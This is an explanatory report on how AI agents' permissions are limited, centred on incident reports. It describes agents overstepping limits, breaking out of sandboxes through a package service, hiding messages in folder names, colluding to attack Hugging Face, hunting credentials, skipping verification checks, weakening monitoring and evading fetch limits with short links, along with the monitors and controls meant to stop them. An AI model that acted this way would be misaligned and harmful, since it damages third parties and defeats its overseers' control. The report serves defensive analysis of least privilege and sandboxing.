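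Clear limits helped the agents even more than they helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, though, and real users would probably leave something out. A condition such as "only files that belong to Alex" could also go into the deletion tool, where ordinary software could check each file's owner and no model would have to interpret the rule.

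### Whether an automated reviewer is a structural limit

An automated reviewer is separate from the agent, as a structural limit is, and some of its failures are safe. If Codex's reviewer crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer, the action doesn't run. An automated reviewer can also stop actions that would be hard to anticipate in a fixed rule. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

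A structural limit must hold whatever the model decides, but automated review depends on the decision of a second model, which relies partly on commands that the first one wrote. The reviewer's decisions can also vary. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, with the original requests each time, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Even auto mode's "hard denies", such as a ban on sending secrets outside the company, work only if the reviewer recognises what a command does.

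Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead Auto-review and don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. They add that Auto-review wouldn't protect against a model that hides its aims, because the model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

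The system's structure therefore guarantees that an action requiring review reaches the reviewer, but not that the reviewer judges it correctly. R(P), the set of outcomes the agent could bring about, still includes the outcomes of any action the reviewer might approve. Adding a reviewer to an agent with full access makes harm less likely but does not reduce the worst-case harm. Adding one to a sandbox that previously allowed no exceptions increases the worst-case harm, because a mistaken approval can let a command run outside the sandbox.

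For unattended work, Codex's "never ask" setting with the sandbox on gives a firmer limit than automated review. Some overnight tasks will fail because a command needs the network, but no model can grant an exception. A company that needs exceptions can still set fixed limits that the reviewer can't override, such as the shop's nightly cap on refunds.

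## Incident reports: agents that got out of sandboxes

A sandbox limits an agent whatever its model outputs, but only while the sandbox stays closed. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations on the internet. OpenAI's agents got out through a service on the company's network. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection left open by mistake. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

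All three had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and the tests required agents to break into computers. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, but good evidence of how sandboxes fail.

### How a sandbox is built

The model usually runs on its developer's servers, and the harness runs the model's commands inside the sandbox. A well-built sandbox has five parts:

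- Isolation from the host computer. A container keeps programs apart but lets them share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a single flaw in the kernel can let a program out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with a kernel of its own. A program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software around it.
- File limits. The sandbox holds only the files that the task needs, and the agent can change only some of them.
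- Blocked outbound traffic. A firewall that the agent can't alter refuses every outgoing connection by default.
- Approved destinations. The firewall makes exceptions for a short list of addresses.
- Credentials kept outside. A separate program, often called a gateway, holds the passwords and keys and adds them to approved requests.

If the overnight support agent also ran scripts, for instance to sort messages, the shop could give it a sandbox like this:

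```
Runs in       a virtual machine, deleted after each night
Files         tonight's messages and the refund rules, read-only
              one scratch folder that the agent can write to
Network       everything blocked, except
                the model
                the shop's gateway
Credentials   none; the gateway holds the logins and the refund key
```

The gateway can do things that the agent can't, so the sandbox restricts the agent only as much as the gateway does. Suppose a programmer later lets the gateway fetch previews of web links. The firewall rules stay the same, but the agent can now reach any web address by requesting a preview. R(P), the set of outcomes the agent could bring about, has to include anything the agent can get an approved destination to do, even through undiscovered flaws.

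### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI's sandboxes had a weakness of this kind. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran them in containers without direct internet access. Because agents often need to install software, it let them use Artifactory, a package service hosted on its own network that could download packages from the internet. Many workloads logged in to the service with the same credential.

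The shared credential let agents write files to the service as well as read them, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could leave each other notes without exploiting any flaw. To reach the internet, they found and exploited flaws that made the service, which needed internet access for its own job, send requests for them. This made the service a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

All three assumptions behind the bound on harm failed. The firewall checked the agents' own connections but not those the service made for them, so some actions bypassed the check. Nobody had counted the service's internet access as part of what the agents could do. The agents later gained administrator rights over the service, which let them change its settings and create new accounts.

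On July 9, an agent also gained full control of the virtual machine running its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls still blocked its direct attempts to reach the internet, so the agent went through the package service instead.

OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and even the company that makes Artifactory did not know about several of the flaws. A structural limit can still depend on what the model can do, so a sandbox that contained last year's models may not contain one that can find new flaws in it.

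### Ten weeks of warnings

Agents had been using the service in unintended ways long before the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
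| July 4–6 | The agents' traffic overloads the service; OpenAI discovers the intrusion and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
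| July 19–20 | After a security alert, OpenAI stops the tests and traces the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI missed at least three chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or its significance.

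OpenAI's July repair fixed the known flaws, but agents could still reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' message board. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way through. They also built a second message board by writing messages in folder names, which required no login. Lampson's warning about covert channels applies here, since almost anything that one program can change and another can read will carry a message. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from this research environment.

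### The damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. Within 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

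On July 19, agents also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they warn that it made errors and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

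A bound calculated for one agent would have been far too low for this group, because the agents divided up the work, shared stolen credentials and built on each other's discoveries. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

### Tasks that the agents could not complete

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

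This is a correlation. Agents also worked longer on unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find and use the message board. But it is plausible that agents that couldn't finish a task by the permitted route kept looking for another, and the package service was one of the few things they could reach.

The same thing had happened with ordinary office work. On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents at web links it couldn't open. It attacked the package service to try to reach them, but failed. The note of May 12 came from an agent that needed a protein database file it couldn't get. OpenAI had set these impossible tasks by accident, and companies will do the same whenever a link breaks or a password expires. Training may also have reinforced this behavior. In several cases, agents received rewards for solutions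 they had reached by tampering with their environment, and this kind of probing became more common over one of the research model's training runs.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, although press reports described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but believed that the scoring software would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

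### How much the instructions mattered

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. This behaviour could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products instead of the sparse prompts used in research. The commercial system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, includes encouragement to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

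These experiments are strong evidence for behavioural safeguards, although OpenAI calls them preliminary and doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt. The reduction seems to come from agents making fewer attempts, not from a tighter sandbox.

A hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk when many agents are running. If it applied equally to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would remain. Seven agents might have achieved much less than 700, but only one needs to find a way out, and in this case it could tell the others.

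The agents' own restraint was less reliable. ExploitGym's instructions limited them to the intended flaw, but they put great effort into getting around that rule. Some agents refused to take part in the attack and called it unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at its height joined in. One agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Like the messaging agent that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, it wrongly treated another agent's message as an instruction from its user.

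### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations.

These agents could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines connected, which neither company noticed. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access.

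The six runs made up three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. Across four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the company was real, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour online, the package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
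- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses after failing to reach its intended target, and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, leaving the total at seven runs.

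Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, but many of those agents may never have had a working connection or any reason to look for one. The rate therefore doesn't show how likely an agent is to attack when it finds an open connection.

The failed assumption was that somebody had worked out R(P) correctly. Anthropic had a bound for a sealed environment, but its agents were running in an open one. Nothing went wrong in the tests to reveal the difference. The January incident went unnoticed for seven months, and neither of the first two victims Anthropic contacted had detected the intrusion.

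The false statement in the prompt gave these agents a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real.

Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through their runs with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it received clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of a similar task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared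 with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Training greatly reduced the failure rate, but 30% is still far too high for a security control.

Anthropic found that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Auto mode's reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations, to prevent this kind of error.

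Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. They are the clearest case for structural limits among these reports, because cutting the connection would have stopped all four models even though each behaved differently.

### Internet access that AISI allowed

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The sandbox worked as designed. Its virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out. But AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools.

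In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

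AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting harm. The team detected the agent through general monitoring of AISI's network, since nobody had built a monitor for the test itself.

The agents' permissions included the whole internet, so no technical boundary failed. Those permissions made W(P), the worst harm the agents could do, too high for the limit to offer any protection. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The last barrier between the agent and the project's users was a person reading a proposed change. AISI notes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance.

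In some runs, agents again left the exercise because a badly configured prompt led them to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within it. But agents also left it in runs where they had what they needed, so making the tasks solvable would not have prevented all of these incidents. According to Out-Law News, AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Training did hold the model back to some extent. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that Mythos 5's own guardrails stopped it from some more extensive hacking.

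### The remedies

The three organisations have since adopted overlapping remedies. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. It is also limiting outbound access to a short list of approved destinations, and isolating or replacing shared services that could let code bypass the controls.

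Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks outside testers to start with no internet access, allow a connection only to the model, and keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Testers have to verify this setup before every test, confirm that each task is solvable, and state the boundaries as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false. AISI is adding finer network controls and will require a reason for each grant of internet access.

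None of these remedies would have prevented all three sets of incidents. The assessments below are inferences from the reports, because nobody has rerun the incidents with each remedy in place.

| Remedy | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network layer | Only if it also restricted the package service | Yes, if someone had configured it separately | No, because access was deliberate |
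| Short list of approved destinations | No, because the package service would have been on it | Yes, if enforced | Partly |
| No shared credentials | Partly; the second message board needed no login | No | No |
| Checks before each run | Perhaps, if the check looked for new flaws | Yes | No |
| Solvable tasks | Probably fewer attempts | Probably fewer attempts | Partly |
| Boundaries stated as instructions | Perhaps fewer attempts | Perhaps, for some models | Perhaps fewer attempts |

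The first four rows are structural, and each protects one of the assumptions behind the bound. A second network layer adds another check to every connection. If each layer failed in 1% of cases and the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01%. But if both layers make an exception for the same package service, one flaw in that service defeats both. OpenAI stresses independence between layers, which is harder to achieve than adding another firewall.

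An approved destination can itself be dangerous. AISI's agents sought tools from the internet, and many such tools are on GitHub, where the agent tried to plant its code. A list that allowed GitHub would have needed another rule letting agents download files but not create accounts or post anything.

A check before each run guards against a wrong estimate of R(P). In Anthropic's incidents, trying to open any outside web page from the test machine would have exposed the error. Unknown flaws need a more demanding check. Anthropic recommends first having the model under test try to break out, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. These attempts should be lengthy, it says, because an escape that happens once in a thousand attempts is likely to occur in a test with thousands of runs. If the model fails to escape, that shows only that it did not find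 a way out this time.

The last two rows depend on the model. Solvable tasks and clear instructions don't close any route, but they give an agent fewer reasons to look for one. They also take little effort, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that instructions can matter a great deal. OpenAI is training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. The shop could add an explicit way for its support agent to give up, such as a "needs a person" label for any ticket whose order record won't open.

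These measures have drawbacks. OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Sealed sandboxes also make some work impossible. OpenAI had allowed the package service because agents needed to install software, and a company that removes such a service has to copy the packages in beforehand.

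All three organisations are also adding monitors that watch agents as they work. Anthropic's can block a tool call before it runs, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But when OpenAI received an alarm on June 27, staff decided to let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alarms unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on software that would stop a test if nobody responds.

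## Incident reports: agents that misused access they had been given

An agent that has the password to a live database can delete the database even if its sandbox works as designed, because the agent's owner gave it that access. Such incidents test least privilege more directly than escapes from test environments do, because someone could have checked beforehand whether the task required that access.

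### A live database during a code freeze

The best-known case dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. According to Lemkin's public posts, it then said the deletion was irreversible, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature.

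The freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt, so it was a behavioural safeguard. The agent needed database tools to build and test the app, but a separate copy of the database with invented records would have been enough. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything, in effect a freeze enforced by software.

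Separating development from the live system means someone has to move each finished change across, and a change that works on invented records can still fail on real ones. People often choose a service like Replit's to avoid this kind of work.

Anthropic has recorded a similar case in its internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. The company attributes the attempt to overeagerness.

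### Deletions with too wide a reach

When a user wanted to "clean up old branches", the agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched many of them and issued a single command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A coding agent needs some access to the server to upload its work, but uploading doesn't require permission to delete other people's branches. If the server refused deletions from the agent's account, the agent could still list old branches for a person to delete.

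Another user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. Limiting the agent to the user's own jobs would have almost no downside, since the cluster can check who owns a job before deleting it and the user never needed the agent to delete anyone else's. An ownership check would not stop the agent from cancelling the wrong one of the user's own jobs.

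In the largest case on record at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) during a long session. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked the commands. Anthropic doesn't say what the user had asked for, so it is hard to tell what access the task needed, but few tasks require an agent to stop processes on that many pods at once. A limit of 20 pods per session would have capped the damage at 1% of them even if auto mode had missed the commands. Engineers who wanted a mass shutdown would then have to approve it or do it themselves.

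### Credentials within reach

Anthropic describes an agent that got an authentication error partway through a task. The agent began searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs can read) for other access tokens rather than asking for help. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found or used one. This is risky because a token issued for one job may work for many others, so the agent's real permissions include those of every token it can find.

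This was probably not an isolated incident. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal pilot use, and in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. In another case from the internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, where other people or programs might have been able to read it.

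Keeping the credentials in a gateway would have prevented the upload, and the agent's search would have found no credentials. However, someone has to connect each service to the gateway. The gateway also doesn't fix the original error, so an unattended task may stop at midnight and wait until someone repairs the login in the morning. An agent that finds another token finishes the work, so the restriction can look like an obstacle even to the people who set it.

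An agent's ability to grant access can matter more than the access it holds. At Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account, and auto mode stopped it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the cloud service would otherwise have accepted the request. If it would have, then R(P), the set of outcomes Claude could bring about, already included everything an administrator can do, because an agent that can grant any role to anyone can grant one to a program it controls.

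The simplest remedy is to let the agent grant only a short list of roles, which would include read-only billing but not administrator. Unusual requests would go to a person. The agent could still give billing access to the wrong employee, but that employee could only read the bills.

### Forms and data on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents and says their real-world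 impact was minimal.

An agent that exploits a flaw is breaking in, not using access it was given. The web forms are a clearer example of excess permission, because the websites accepted them from anyone and the agents had browsers that could send them.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

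Sending a tip was close to what the agent had been assigned to do, since it is the obvious task on such a page. The agent could have read pages and proposed tasks for them without being able to submit anything. It did need that ability to carry out the tasks, but Anthropic could have used copies of the pages that accept a form and discard it. Copying randomly chosen websites takes work, though, and the copies would miss some of the complications of real ones.

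Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, describes a case in which practice copies of the site failed to load, and Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the live State Department site in May and August. The developers knew which addresses the agents were supposed to use, so they could easily have restricted the browser to those addresses. The agents would then have had nowhere to send the forms. The test would have produced no result until somebody fixed the practice site, but a test on the wrong site has little value anyway.

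A company could let agents that research topics on the open web read pages but not submit forms. This rule would have stopped the false tip and the visa applications, but not all of the behaviour in the October report. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one agent queried a state agency's database without paying its fee. The software that fetches web pages may not be able to distinguish such a query from ordinary reading. A list of approved sites could prevent it, but would block most of the open web. Without such a list, the agency has to enforce the fee on its own server.

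A short link forwards the visitor to another address, so a tool that checks only the address the agent requests can end up at one that its rules forbid. The tool has to check every address along the way. Creating a short link also leaves a record on an outside link-shortening service, and the operator of one contacted Anthropic about it.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour. The suspension works regardless of how a model behaves, but it also prevents tests in which Anthropic deliberately gave Claude access to grade it on real-world tasks. Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case in the report, but this is weak evidence that they would catch workarounds nobody has seen yet. Restoring access would therefore replace a firm limit with one that depends partly on recognising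 bad behaviour.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise complete a task, and is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. The visa forms, the search for tokens and the package-service attacks at OpenAI all began when something didn't work. Companies tend to test an agent's permissions on tasks that go well, but agents often use excess permissions after an error.

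### Checks that an agent can turn off

In another of Anthropic's examples, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran the command with an option that skips verification. The check could not protect shared infrastructure from an agent that skipped it. The release server could make the check compulsory by ignoring the option when the request comes from an agent. An engineer with a separate credential would then have to override the check in an emergency.

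OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission to do so. This is a good reason to give agents no access to such controls.

### Access held and access needed

Published accounts seldom list all of an agent's permissions, so some entries under "access held" are inferences from what the agent did or attempted. The limits and their drawbacks are also estimates.

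| Task | Access held | Access needed | Limit | Cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an app (Replit) | The live database | A copy with invented records | A login for the copy only | An extra step for each release |
| Clean up old branches | Deletion on the shared server | Deletion on the user's computer | Server refuses the agent's deletions | A person deletes shared branches |
| Cancel the user's job | Deletion of any job | Deletion of the user's jobs | Ownership check | Almost none |
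| Continue after a login error | Any token in files or settings | One working login | Credentials kept in a gateway | Setup for each service; stalled tasks |
| Set up read-only billing access | Power to grant any role | Power to grant one role | Short list of roles | Administrators handle the exceptions |
| Release software | An option to skip the check | The release command alone | Compulsory check on the server | Slower emergency fixes |
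| Practise visa forms | The live site | The practice site | Approved addresses only | No test while the practice site is down |
| Try out tasks on random web pages | Forms on any website | Reading, and forms on copies | No submissions to live sites | Copies to build; less realistic tests |

In most rows, the task required the same kind of tool that caused the harm, but with access to less. A reviewer who asked only whether a coding agent needs a database tool, or whether a billing assistant needs to grant roles, would have approved nearly all of this access. Reviewers also have to ask which database the agent needs to use and which roles it needs to grant.

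The limits also differ in how much the developers have to know in advance. An ownership check works for any job a user wants to cancel. A list of approved addresses works only if the developers can name the sites, as they could for the visa forms. They could not have listed the random web pages, so the limit in that case has to depend on the type of action instead of the destination.

### How often agents misuse their access

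Incident reports rarely include the number of times an agent could have misused its access but didn't. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected.

A large total can also be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million would count hundreds of millions of transcripts in which the agent showed no sign of having had the opportunity to cause one.

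The number of reported incidents also depends on what reviewers look for. The September search looked for cases at least as serious as the four already known, so it would not have counted an invented police tip. Anthropic found most of the October cases after it extended its review to less serious behaviour, and it is still examining more transcripts. A rise in published incidents could therefore reflect a more careful search, more use of agents or worse behaviour, and readers can't tell which from the reports alone.

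AISI's cybersecurity challenge is one of the few cases with enough data to calculate how often agents misused their access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other six models did so in one of their 79 runs. But the runs were not independent, since some agents used accounts left by earlier ones, and results from a hacking task with safeguards off don't show how an agent would behave in a support inbox.

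Continuous monitoring can estimate how often a model gets around restrictions in ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found this in less than 0.01% of completions (individual model replies). This may still be too often for unattended work. If the overnight support agent makes 300 tool calls a night, each from a separate completion, a rate of exactly 0.01% would mean an attempt on about 11 nights a year. The true rate could be much lower, since 0.01% is only an upper limit, or higher, since monitoring may miss some cases.

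### Cases that limits prevented

Incident reports are also a poor measure of how well limits work, because there is usually nothing to report when a limit works. If Replit's agent had only had a login for a test copy of the database, Lemkin might have lost an afternoon's work and not reported it. Companies with narrow permissions are likely to be underrepresented in published incidents, but nobody knows by how much.

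An automated reviewer keeps a record of what it blocks, but the record is hard to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode's reviewer has refused at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work", but wrongful refusals alone could produce that figure. In March, Anthropic found that the reviewer wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Someone would have to examine the refused actions to find out how many were dangerous.

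Fixed limits can produce a similar record if the enforcement point logs each refusal. The shop's payment software could save every request for a refund above $100 or to the wrong card, and staff could check each month whether these came from attacks, mistakes or badly written rules. The log still wouldn't include harm the agent never attempted because it had no suitable tool. To measure that, a company would have to randomly assign broad or narrow permissions to otherwise identical agents and compare the results, preferably on a copy of its systems where they can't do real damage.

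## Surveys and official guidance: what organisations do and are told to do

Surveys ask developers and organisations directly how they limit their agents, though the answers may not match what they do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) examines how software practitioners respond when a coding agent asks for permission. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August and turned the answers into a survey that 115 others completed. Eight respondents had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about these requests. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, and half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

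### How developers say they decide

The stated preferences are close to least privilege. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Most said they would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%).

People may grant more access than they realise. Many Claude Code users, for example, allow every Python command, probably without realising how much that permits. Read-only access is also less safe than respondents seem to assume, because it can expose secrets.

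Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third of all respondents said they had become less careful over time. Yet 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people said this without also saying that they read the requests carefully. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

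Some researchers have proposed software that uses a person's past approvals to learn which actions no longer need approval. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. If a supervisor hurriedly approved 50 refunds on a busy morning, the software might stop requesting approval for refunds.

Interviewees also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project. Limiting access to one project's folder would have stopped the first agent but probably not the second, because a README usually sits in the same folder as the code.

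A third interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out anything that needs the password. A gateway that holds the password can enforce the broader refusal by rejecting every request that would use it.

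These accounts come from a few interviews. After a trial run, the researchers dropped their survey question about unexpected behaviour, so the study can't show how common such cases are.

### What companies say they have delegated

Many surveys of whole organisations come from companies that sell security products. Zorz (2026) reported on one such survey in October in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. In it, 70% of organisations said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

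Illumio published its survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). Illumio sells network segmentation, software that divides a company's network so that trouble in one part can't spread to the rest. It therefore benefits if companies conclude that they should restrict what their agents can reach.

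A company that still approves every payment but lets an agent close support tickets would count towards Illumio's 70%, so the figure isn't the share of agents that work without sign-off. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI-based threat detection, 70% of security professionals said that AI in their security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, acts with human approval, and 14% said it can act independently. Both results could be accurate, because Darktrace asked about the usual arrangement in one team and Illumio asked about any decision a company had handed over.

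In Illumio's survey, 69% of respondents considered restricting AI's access more important than anticipating every possible danger. However, only 25% named a definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Some of the other 75% may have such a definition but rank two other controls higher.

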